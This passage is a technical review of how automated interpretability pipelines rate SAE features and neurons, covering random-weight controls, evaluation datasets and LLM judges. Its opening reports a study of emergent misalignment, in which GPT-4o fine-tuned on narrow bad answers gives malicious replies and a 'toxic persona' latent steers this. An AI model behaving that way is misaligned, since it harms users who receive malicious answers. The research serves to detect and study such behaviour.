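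Wang and colleagues used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pre-training. They then applied the SAE to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after further training on bad answers.

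To find the relevant latents, the researchers measured how much each one's average activation rose on 44 test prompts. They took a thousand candidates with large increases, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. One of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original chat model give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. They limited the steering so that no more than 10 percent of responses became incoherent.

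This is good evidence that an SAE trained on pre-training text can find directions that still influence a chat model. However, the researchers chose the ten latents from 2.1 million for their effect on behavior, so other latents may not transfer as well.

Post-training could also create new patterns for which the SAE has no latent. The SAE would then omit these patterns or represent them poorly with existing latents, and a search through the latents would miss them. One check is to compare how accurately the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations and the base model's.

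Even when a latent carries over to another model, its description may become inaccurate. Suppose a latent fires on customer-service scripts in ordinary web text. In a chat model, it might fire on most of the assistant's replies, and "customer-service scripts" would no longer describe it well. To test for this, a researcher can record activations from the chat model on suitable text and repeat the rating. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by interpreting their latents with examples from both pre-training and chat datasets.

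### Rating features in a model that has learned nothing

If a high score were evidence that the subject model had learned something, a model with random parameters should score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They compared each trained model with three random versions. For two of these, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Only one of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. The third version was Pythia before training. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so its input had no consistent relation to the text.

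The researchers trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the overall pattern.

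Models with random weights can score well because they still process each token consistently. A given word enters the model as the same vector each time, and the random weights turn it into a pattern that an SAE can detect. One feature in a randomized Pythia fires on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Another, in the untrained Pythia, fires on "trainers", whether the word means shoes, people or training devices. The description "the word 'trainers'" would be accurate, and a judge could easily use it to pick out the right tokens.

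Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate such single-word features from more abstract ones. They used the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there depend less on individual words. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

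Entropy alone is not enough to identify an abstract feature, because it was also high for the control, whose features fired on unrelated tokens. Combining it with the score is more useful and shows a difference that the average score hides. In the random models, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor scores, whereas the trained model also had some features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that one description covered many different words.

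Heap and colleagues cite a study of board-game models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They suggest that language is different because many concepts are rare in text and closely tied to particular words, while an important chess concept need not be rare. An SAE could therefore find meaningful-looking features in a language model before the model has learned anything.

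Some of the overlap may also come from the particular pipeline. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reports that interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought that the automated rating method partly explained them.

A feature in a random model can score highly because the description fits its activations, but the score does not show that the model learned the feature or uses it. The same is true of a high score on a trained model, where a feature for a single word may only be detecting the input. Detection, fuzzing and three of FADE's four scores compare a description with activations, so they can't show whether the model learned the feature or uses it. FADE's fourth score, faithfulness, is of little use for a random model, which does not produce meaningful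 text to steer.

### Rating features from a partly random SAE

Korznikov and colleagues ran a different kind of control. They kept the subject model trained and made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder computes the latents' activations, and its decoder holds their directions. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the decoder and the thresholds for firing. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

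The ratings covered 200 latents sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its top examples. A separate instance of the same model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent, as half of them did. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the average detection score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. The scores come from a single run, so the small gap could be chance. Some descriptions of soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents were quite abstract, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

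The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, because training can move a latent a long way toward a meaningful direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95, and performance on tests other than reconstruction fell only slightly, but those results do not include ratings of descriptions.

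The random encoder is a better control for descriptions, because a description covers when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Scores were much lower with this control, but about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7, a substantial share for latents with random firing patterns. The share is probably this high because the subject model places similar texts close together, so even a random direction with a high threshold can pick out texts that have something in common. Scores for these latents would then reflect structure in the subject model that the SAE did not have to discover.

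Korznikov and colleagues also found smaller gaps between the trained SAE and the baselines than one might expect on other tests. They measured how well a single latent could predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city while leaving others intact. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. At layer 12, the frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE in predicting concepts, scoring 0.69 against 0.72. In editing facts, the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE, scoring 0.73 against 0.72, but the frozen decoder reached only about 0.56.

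Across three random seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. The choice of layer affected what the tests could detect. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing facts, but these similar scores may only mean that the test does not work well at that layer.

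They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of all the features, mainly the most common ones, while still explaining about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Real models differ from this simplified setup, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

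Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training the three baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE design, then comparing the SAE with the baselines on each measure separately.

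## Why should the evaluation dataset resemble the training data?

A pipeline can check a description only against the text that researchers run through the subject model. If that text lacks some of the situations in which a feature fires, neither the explainer nor the judge receives examples of them. Puri and colleagues mention only briefly that the dataset should ideally be close to the subject model's training data, but the requirement is important.

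Suppose a feature fires on the closing lines of letters, including "Yours sincerely" in business letters, "lots of love" in family ones and the signatures under an open letter. If the evaluation dataset contained only chemistry papers, the feature might never fire, and a researcher would count it as dead. If it contained only office e-mails, the description "sign-offs in business e-mails" would score well despite being too narrow. If it contained only court opinions, the strongest activations might fall on the names of the judges who signed them, and the explainer could reasonably answer "names of judges". Testing the descriptions on held-out sentences from the same dataset would not expose these mistakes.

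Any large and varied dataset would make such errors less likely, but the training data is preferable because it shaped the features. A neuron usually comes to behave as it does because this helps the model predict its training text, and an SAE latent because this helps reconstruct the model's activity on the SAE's training text. Those texts should therefore contain the situations in which the feature is useful. This argument is weaker for features that training did little to shape, such as the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in models with random weights.

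The evaluation dataset should match the training data in its proportions of different kinds of text, as well as in the kinds it covers. Suppose a feature fires on French text and on recipes, and its description is "French text". If 90 percent of the passages that activate it in the training data are French, a perfect judge would accept 90 percent of the activating passages and reject nearly all the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.95. On an English-language cooking website, where perhaps 5 percent of the activating passages are French, the same description would score about 0.53. Both scores are correct for the text they were measured on, but the first better reflects what the feature does in the model.

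### One neuron on three corpora

The best-known case of a misleading corpus involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) chose neurons in the model's final layer, collected the sentences that activated each one most strongly and looked for a common pattern.

The researchers first gave the model 164,246 questions from Quora. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so it would have been natural to describe the neuron as responding to "questions about song titles". They then gave the same model 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, and the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters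 taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. An automated pipeline would probably have produced a confident description from any one of these datasets, and fresh sentences from the same dataset would have supported it.

To measure how common this was, the team sampled 25 neurons at random, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten top sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. Across four corpora (the three above and a second sample of Wikipedia), they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. One set of sentences could contribute several patterns, so differences between corpora don't fully explain this number.

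Random directions in BERT's activations did as well as neurons, showing patterns in 27 of 33 cases. As with the random encoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested, a coherent set of top examples does not show that the model has learned to detect anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's activity alone which corpus a sentence came from, so the sentences furthest along any direction are in a different region for each corpus. The second is that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences at the end of any direction tend to have something in common. In support of this, the top sentences were more like close neighbors of one another in directions where annotators had found a pattern than in directions where they had not. The third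 is that annotators tend to see patterns. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another recorded 23 in 40.

Some of the neurons' meaning held across all four corpora. The team sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs in a single corpus. It happened for 23 to 30 percent of pairs in each corpus and for 1.9 percent in all four at once, far more than chance would produce across four corpora. Lists of top sentences are a poor way to find such consistent effects, partly because a sentence expresses many concepts and may share a different one with its neighbors in the list.

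Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and on the same collection of novels, so two of the three readings of neuron 221 came from text that BERT had learned from. The evaluation dataset therefore needs to resemble the whole training mixture, not just part of it, and the pipeline needs to use more than the strongest examples. When the team compared the top ten activations from two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, a top-ten list from the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them. Puri and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing examples from the top thousand sentences, but a corpus with weaker activations could still be missing from those thousand.

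The study is a limited guide to current pipelines, which record activations on every token. It used one summary of each sentence, taken from a special token at the start. It also studied neurons rather than SAE features, many of which follow a particular word so closely that a change of corpus should matter less. However, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) still raises the illusion as a problem for work that uses dataset samples to find a neuron's concept.

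### Which training data?

"Training data" can mean the subject model's pretraining text, the conversations its developers used in post-training, or the text on which researchers trained an SAE. Only the first two affect a neuron. All three may matter for an SAE latent, because the SAE's training text determines which latents exist.

Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured the effect of the SAE's text. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. One SAE learned from the Pile, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each did better on its own kind of text:

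| SAE's training text | Test text | Variation explained | Latents active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81% | 57 |
| Pile | Chats | 75% | 75 |
| Chats | Pile | 74% | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 81% | 63 |

On unfamiliar text, the SAEs used more latents and still explained less of the model's activity. These differences were modest, but they were much larger for one concept, refusal. When a chat model receives a harmful request, its activity shifts in a consistent direction that leads it to refuse. Kissane and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, then tried to reconstruct it from a few latents. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

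The best refusal latent in the chat SAE fires mainly on control tokens that follow a harmful request. Control tokens mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. The closest match in the Pile SAE fires around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and appears to represent harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to have a latent for them.

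A latent's rating can depend heavily on the text and its formatting. A researcher who rated the chat latent on ordinary sentences would probably conclude that it was dead, because those sentences contain no control tokens. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the Pile text into the model's chat format too, as though each passage were an instruction.

Their own interpretation of the latents has the opposite problem. They judged the top three latents from the Pile SAE to be harder to interpret than those from the chat SAE, but they took the examples for both from about four million tokens of chats. One of the Pile latents fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and might have been easier to interpret with examples from the Pile. The comparison is a fair test of which SAE helps to explain refusal in conversations, but it is weaker evidence that the Pile SAE's latents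 are inherently hard to interpret.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base version of the model. A base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this task, the training text therefore mattered more than which model the activations came from. They acknowledge that they used one small model and trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, which is a weakness because SAEs differ even when trained on identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values, shared only 30 percent of their features. Some of the apparent effect of the Pile may therefore be due to chance in a single training run.

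Researchers sometimes train an SAE on text chosen to match a planned test. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features separate the meanings of a word, such as "space" in "walked in outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". Their test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. It checks whether the same latent is the most active on the word in both sentences. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 small either on in-domain text, from the dataset that also supplied the test, or on open-domain text, from the general web corpus RedPajama. In-domain text was the default. Training on it gives the SAE a good chance to learn the distinctions that the test requires, but a downloaded SAE trained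 on web text may not make them equally well.

The amount of text and the way researchers select it also change which features an SAE learns, and description scores may not reflect this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million tokens, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million. Description scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher.

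Ghosh and colleagues also compared a random selection of the model's activity with one that favored points far from those already chosen. The varied selection gave better description scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but the random selection, which keeps the original proportions, was better for reconstructing the model's activity. An SAE can therefore get better ratings from less representative data, so choosing a training set by its description scores could produce features that are easy to describe but give a poorer account of what the model usually does.

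### Text that the model writes itself

Meta does not disclose the training data for its Llama models, so nobody outside the company can sample from it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead used text generated by the subject model, which should be roughly similar because a language model learns to imitate its training text. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, let it write freely, and trained SAEs on the output.

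To test these SAEs, they trained each one twice from different random starting values and counted the features that appeared both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent of features reappeared with text the model had generated itself, compared with 13 to 22 percent with three instruction-and-answer datasets, which were unfamiliar to Pythia because it is a base model. For Pythia 1.4B, however, the self-generated text was clearly better than only one of the three datasets.

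Cho and colleagues compared text written by the models themselves with the Pile and FineWeb on five models, and found that ordinary web text was at least as good. In four of the models, the self-written text gave the lowest share of repeated features. They conclude that web collections are varied enough to cover what these models know. A broad public corpus may therefore be a reasonable evaluation dataset when the training data isn't public.

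SAEs trained on self-written text also had fewer "fake" features in five of seven models. Cho and colleagues call a feature fake if it fires more than 10 percent of the time on random sequences of tokens, which suggests that it does not respond to anything meaningful. The two exceptions were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. These exceptions make sense if the benefit comes from resemblance to the training data, since self-written text can only approximate the data that the Pile already provides.

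Text generated by the subject model could also be used to rate its features. Cho and colleagues generated between 58 million and 180 million tokens per model, and the test set that Puri and colleagues used has 138 million, so generating enough text is feasible. But text that a model writes freely has gaps. Only 0.4 percent of Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared as the first token in its text, so many kinds of opening were missing. Rare subjects may be missing too, and a rating pipeline most needs examples of those. Cho and colleagues did not assess whether individual features were interpretable, so their experiments do not test whether self-written text is suitable for ratings.

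### How much text is enough?

An evaluation dataset that matches the training data perfectly can still be too small to test a rare concept. If a fraction f of sentences contain the concept, a random sample of N sentences will include N × f of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is about e^(−N × f).

A concept that appears in one sentence in 100,000 should appear about 54 times in Puri and colleagues' test set of 5,443,427 sentences. A random sample of 500 sentences, the number the judge rates, would contain 0.005 examples on average, so about 200 such samples would be expected to contain one example between them. For a concept that appears in one sentence in ten million, even the full test set would have a 58 percent chance of containing no examples.

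FADE avoids this problem by choosing sentences according to the feature's activation. If the feature fires most strongly on the 54 examples, the top 50 sentences will all be examples, so the judge will have plenty to rate. The method fails when the feature does not fire on the described concept, because the 54 examples are then scattered among millions of other sentences and the judge will probably see none of them. A pipeline therefore has trouble finding the examples of a rare concept that would prove a description wrong.

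The sentences used for writing descriptions come from a larger set of about 89 million. A concept that occurs in one sentence in 100,000 should appear there about 890 times, slightly fewer than the thousand top sentences from which the pipeline draws its examples. Only extremely rare features would be short of relevant examples. If a feature fired on only 89 sentences, or one in a million, and the pipeline filled the rest of the thousand with sentences on which the feature did not fire, a draw of 15 would include only one or two relevant examples.

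Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2 through Gemma 2 9B, in passages of 256 tokens, and counted how often each feature fired in SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30 percent of the features fired fewer than 200 times, including the 15 percent that never fired. Their pipeline shows the explainer 40 examples and needs others for scoring, so a feature that fires only a few dozen times may not provide enough for both.

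Passage length and the choice of corpus had a large effect on how many features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Lengthening the passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, reduced the share that never fired from 15 percent to 5 percent. Some features presumably depend on material hundreds of tokens earlier, which a short passage cuts off. When the researchers kept the passages at 256 tokens but switched to the Pile, which they consider a closer match for the SAEs' training data, the share that never fired fell to 1 percent and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell to 15 percent. In an SAE of this size, the difference between 15 percent and 1 percent is about 18,000 features per layer that would look dead on the original corpus but not on the Pile.

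The smaller SAE for the same model, with about 16,000 features, was less sensitive to the choice of dataset. Only around 10 percent of its features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. If they are right, it matters more for larger SAEs that the evaluation dataset resembles the training data. However, features in larger SAEs also tend to fire less often on any text, which would account for some of the difference.

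### What researchers use, and how they prepare it

Puri and colleagues compare the text used in several earlier pipelines with the text used in their own. They report that Transluce used all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenAI's 2023 study had the closest match to the subject model's training data, since the company could use GPT-2's own.

| Pipeline | Text for recording activations | Relation to the training data |
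|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | WebText | The data that trained GPT-2 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 | The corpus that trained their Llama SAEs; a looser match for the Gemma SAEs |
| Transluce | FineWeb and LMSYS chats | Public stand-ins for web text and conversations |
| Puri and colleagues | The Pile, without copyrighted material | A public stand-in for varied training text |

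Google has not published the training mixture for its Gemma models, so researchers can only guess which public text resembles it. They also have to guess for Llama. The evaluation dataset can match the training data exactly for models such as Pythia, whose training data anyone can download.

RedPajama-v2 is particularly suitable for Paulo and colleagues' Llama SAEs because they trained those SAEs on it. Transluce's mixture makes sense for a chat model, since web pages alone would contain few examples of a user asking for help and an assistant replying. Puri and colleagues rated neurons in the same Llama model on the Pile, where any neuron that responds mainly to the form of a conversation would rarely fire.

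The Pile covers many kinds of text, but in unusual proportions. Puri and colleagues took about 6 gigabytes from its training portion and kept the original balance of sources. General web pages make up 32 percent, and medical and biological papers and abstracts another 25 percent. Physics, mathematics and computer science preprints, court opinions and patents together make up about 26 percent, and Wikipedia less than 3 percent. Keeping this balance helps only as far as it resembles that of the subject model's training data. If Gemma's developers used a smaller share of medical papers, for instance, a feature with one medical meaning and one everyday meaning would look more medical than it is.

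Preprocessing can make the evaluation dataset less like the training data. Puri and colleagues split the text into sentences, removed the shortest and longest 5 percent, and discarded duplicates and sentences containing only numbers or symbols. The remaining sentences average about 25 tokens. The subject model processes each one alone, although it was trained on much longer passages. A feature that fires when a name appears for the second time in a story, or on the last step of a long proof, may never fire on a single sentence.

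Each of the other steps removes something that a feature might detect. A copyright notice that appears thousands of times on the web appears only once after the researchers delete duplicates, so a feature that detects such notices would look extremely rare. The length limits remove one-word replies and perhaps some code, since software designed to split ordinary prose can treat a long stretch of code as one sentence.

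There are still good reasons to use sentences. The shortest and longest items are often fragments or errors, and duplicates could fill a feature's list of top examples with copies of the same line. A judge can also tell more easily whether a concept is expressed in a sentence than in a page that touches on many concepts. A pipeline could keep part of this advantage by letting the subject model read the full passage and showing the judge only the part around the activation. Paulo and colleagues similarly record activations in 256-token passages but show the explainer 32 tokens at a time. Their explainer can still miss the cause of an activation if it lies outside those 32 tokens, as they acknowledge for features that respond to long contexts.

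### When different text makes a better test

The main argument against relying on resemblance is that people often want a description to hold in situations that the training data rarely covers. Someone who uses a feature to detect harmful requests needs it to work on new phrasings, and a test on familiar text cannot show that it does. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets for this reason. The Quora questions alone would have been a poor basis for describing neuron 221, but they helped refute a description based on Wikipedia.

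Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may describe a feature for an English-language concept as though it represented the concept in general, but would mention the language if the feature responded to German, for example. A feature that fires only on English greetings could therefore be described as "greetings". This description would appear correct when tested on mostly English text, even if the subject model's training data was also mostly English. Testing it on a few hundred greetings in other languages would reveal the error.

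More abstract concepts raise the same difficulty because they look different from one subject to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, a model's ability to recognize whether a question can be answered. They tested SAE features for Gemma 2 on varied datasets, some of which they built. They assume that an interpretability method needs to find abstract features that hold across domains. A feature that appears to detect unanswerable questions in one dataset may only be detecting topics or phrasings common in that dataset.

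However, a bad score on unfamiliar text is harder to interpret than one on familiar text. The description may be wrong, or the feature may behave erratically because neither the model nor the SAE has learned to handle such text. The drop from 81 to 75 percent when Kissane and colleagues applied the Pile SAE to chats is a mild form of the second problem. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart more easily if they report scores for familiar and unfamiliar text separately. A description that scores well only on familiar text probably needs a qualification, such as "in English".

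A specialist, by contrast, may care about only one domain. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a model processes clinical notes, and a feature fires on "discharge" whether the word refers to a patient, a soldier or a battery. On a broad corpus, the description "patients leaving the hospital" would have low purity because it omits two meanings. On clinical notes, its purity would be nearly perfect, and the hospital has little reason to care about the other two meanings. But the score would apply only to clinical notes, so the hospital would have to repeat the test before using the feature on other text, such as its legal correspondence.

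Kissane and colleagues recommend that practitioners consider training a new SAE on text from their own domain when existing ones fail. Testing the new SAE on that domain then also matches its training data. A dataset may be too narrow, however. When a reader raised this possibility in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the reply was a guess that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations of them. If so, the features would become harder to describe, as Puri and colleagues suspect happens in larger SAEs.

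## Should the judge be an open or a closed model?

An open judge is a model whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models. A closed judge, such as GPT-4o mini, runs only on its developer's servers, and researchers pay to send it text. Researchers have more freedom in choosing the judge than the subject model, because they only need the judge to read and write text and don't need to see its activations.

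Published evidence suggests that a large open model rates text roughly as well as a cheap closed one, so the choice often depends on price, privacy and whether other researchers can repeat the work. But much of this evidence measures how closely language models agree with one another, and the main comparison of open and closed judges covers only models from 2024.

### How well open models reproduce GPT-4o's ratings

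To find out how small a judge could be, Puri and colleagues had several models rate sentences for how clearly each expressed a description, on FADE's scale of 0 to 2. The descriptions were Neuronpedia's, for SAE features in Gemma-2-2b. They took GPT-4o as the standard because of its results on general benchmarks. It found no sign of the concept in 243,233 sentences, a partial match in 24,766 and a clear expression in 19,716. The table shows how often each of the other models gave the same rating:

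| Judge | Type | Absent (0) | Partial (1) | Clear (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Open | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

Larger Llama models generally did better, and Puri and colleagues conclude that anything smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model is probably inadequate. All five models did badly on partial matches, but FADE discards those. The largest Llama was compressed to 4 bits per weight, so the full version might do slightly better.

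Puri and colleagues call the largest Llama comparable to GPT-4o mini, but the two models make different mistakes. The Llama model recognized more of the clear expressions, while GPT-4o mini was less likely to rate a concept as present when GPT-4o rated it absent. The Llama model averages 91 percent to GPT-4o mini's 86 percent if absent and clear texts count equally, but GPT-4o mini leads by 88 percent to 84 percent if every sentence counts equally. The second measure is a poor guide, because a program that rated every sentence 0 would match GPT-4o 84.5 percent of the time.

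The published table also has a column called "Valid", which the caption defines as the percentage of samples that a model classified correctly. The column may actually show the percentage of ratings in a usable format, since Puri and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B often broke the required format when it wrote descriptions. It can't show overall agreement with GPT-4o, because Llama-3.2-1B's value of 8.8 percent is lower than all three of the class figures that would be averaged. If the column does show usable ratings, this model's other figures come from less than a tenth of the sentences. The separate figures for each class are a better basis for comparing judges.

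### Why errors on absent concepts matter most

Most sentences do not express any given concept, so even a low error rate on these sentences produces many errors. GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6 percent of the sentences where the concept was absent, or about 16,000, nearly as many as the 19,716 that clearly expressed a concept. The largest Llama disagreed on 11.3 percent, or about 27,500. FADE discards any sentence that the judge grades 1, so those errors are harmless, but a grade of 2 puts the sentence in the wrong group. The table does not show how many errors received each grade.

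For example, suppose a judge rates 500 sentences in the same proportions, so that GPT-4o would rate 34 as clearly expressing the concept and 423 as not expressing it at all. Suppose also that the feature fires more strongly on each of the 34 than on any of the 423, and that a quarter of the judge's errors on the 423 are grades of 2. GPT-4o mini would correctly choose 27 of the 34 sentences and wrongly add 7 others. The largest Llama would choose 32 and add 12, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama would choose 29 and add 19.

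The feature should get a perfect responsiveness score, but the wrongly added sentences prevent this. They have no special relation to the feature, so each has a higher activation than about half of the absent texts, with ties counting as half. Let T be the number of sentences that the judge chooses correctly and F the number that it adds by mistake. If all its other errors are grades of 1, and we ignore the sentences with partial matches, then

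AUROC = (T + F/2) / (T + F), and G = 2 × AUROC − 1 = T / (T + F).

A perfect feature's score is therefore the share of the judge's choices that are correct. For the same feature and description, this gives 0.79 with GPT-4o mini, 0.73 with the largest Llama and 0.60 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The assumption about a quarter of the errors is a guess, but any similar assumption would lower the scores.

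The judge's errors lower scores more for rare concepts. If only 15 of the 500 sentences express the concept, GPT-4o mini would find 12 of them and wrongly add about 8 of the other 485, for a score of 0.60. In FADE, a low responsiveness score for a rare concept may therefore be due to the judge's errors.

For the same reason, scores from different judges are not comparable. If one team reports a responsiveness of 0.73 with a Llama judge and another reports 0.79 with GPT-4o mini, their descriptions could be equally good. Within one study, a judge that is too generous lowers the scores of all the methods, so the ranking may still be correct, though methods that favor rare concepts would be at a disadvantage.

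FADE calculates clarity from sentences that the judge writes, not from these ratings. The comparison with GPT-4o covers only rating, and a judge that rates poorly could still write good sentences.

### Do judges agree with people?

Agreement with GPT-4o is useful only if GPT-4o's ratings are right, and Puri and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings. This matters less in detection, where the feature's activations show whether the judge was correct. A comparison with people is still useful there, because the descriptions are meant for people, who may get more or less from them than a judge does. It matters more in FADE, where the judge decides whether a text expresses a concept and only human readers can confirm that decision.

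*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on a detection test. The annotators worked on 30 latents from SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. For each one, they studied its activating examples, wrote their own description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. One latent fires on words for round shapes. Its test passages included a "circular polished silver bezel" and the "eleventh round" of a sports season, where "round" does not describe a shape.

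The annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's on 97.3 percent of 1,350 predictions. Each annotator wrote a new description, so this figure measures agreement across the whole pipeline, from examples to predictions. The high agreement suggests that the latents were easy to describe, so the result is less informative about difficult ones.

Human and GPT-5-mini scores agreed less well for individual latents, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators. One reason may be that each score comes from 15 predictions, so changing one answer moves it by almost 7 percentage points. Scores in this study were also high, averaging about 0.92 for most SAE designs, and small errors affect a correlation more when the true differences between latents are small.

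Jin and colleagues also repeated their ratings with the larger GPT-5. The two judges' ratings had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94 for each of five SAE designs, and both judges ranked the designs in the same order. But with GPT-5-mini the top four designs differed by only 0.012, about as much as the uncertainty the team reports across repeated training runs. Both judges rated one design clearly worse, but neither set of ratings gives much reason to prefer any of the other four. Both models also come from OpenAI, so they could share errors.

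Some researchers ask the judge for an opinion instead of a prediction. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the texts that activate a feature and asked for a category, an explanation and an interpretability score from 1 to 5. They gave human annotators the same task for 100 features. The annotators and GPT-4o put nearly the same share of features into each of three categories (low-level, high-level and undiscernible), and most of their scores differed by less than two points.

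This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two raters can use each category equally often and still disagree about which features belong in it. If people called 40 features low-level and 40 high-level, and GPT-4o reversed all 80, the shares would be identical. The scores have a similar problem, because this SAE design averaged above 4.4 out of 5. Two raters who gave nearly every feature a 4 or a 5 would rarely differ by more than a point, even if they never agreed on which features deserved a 5.

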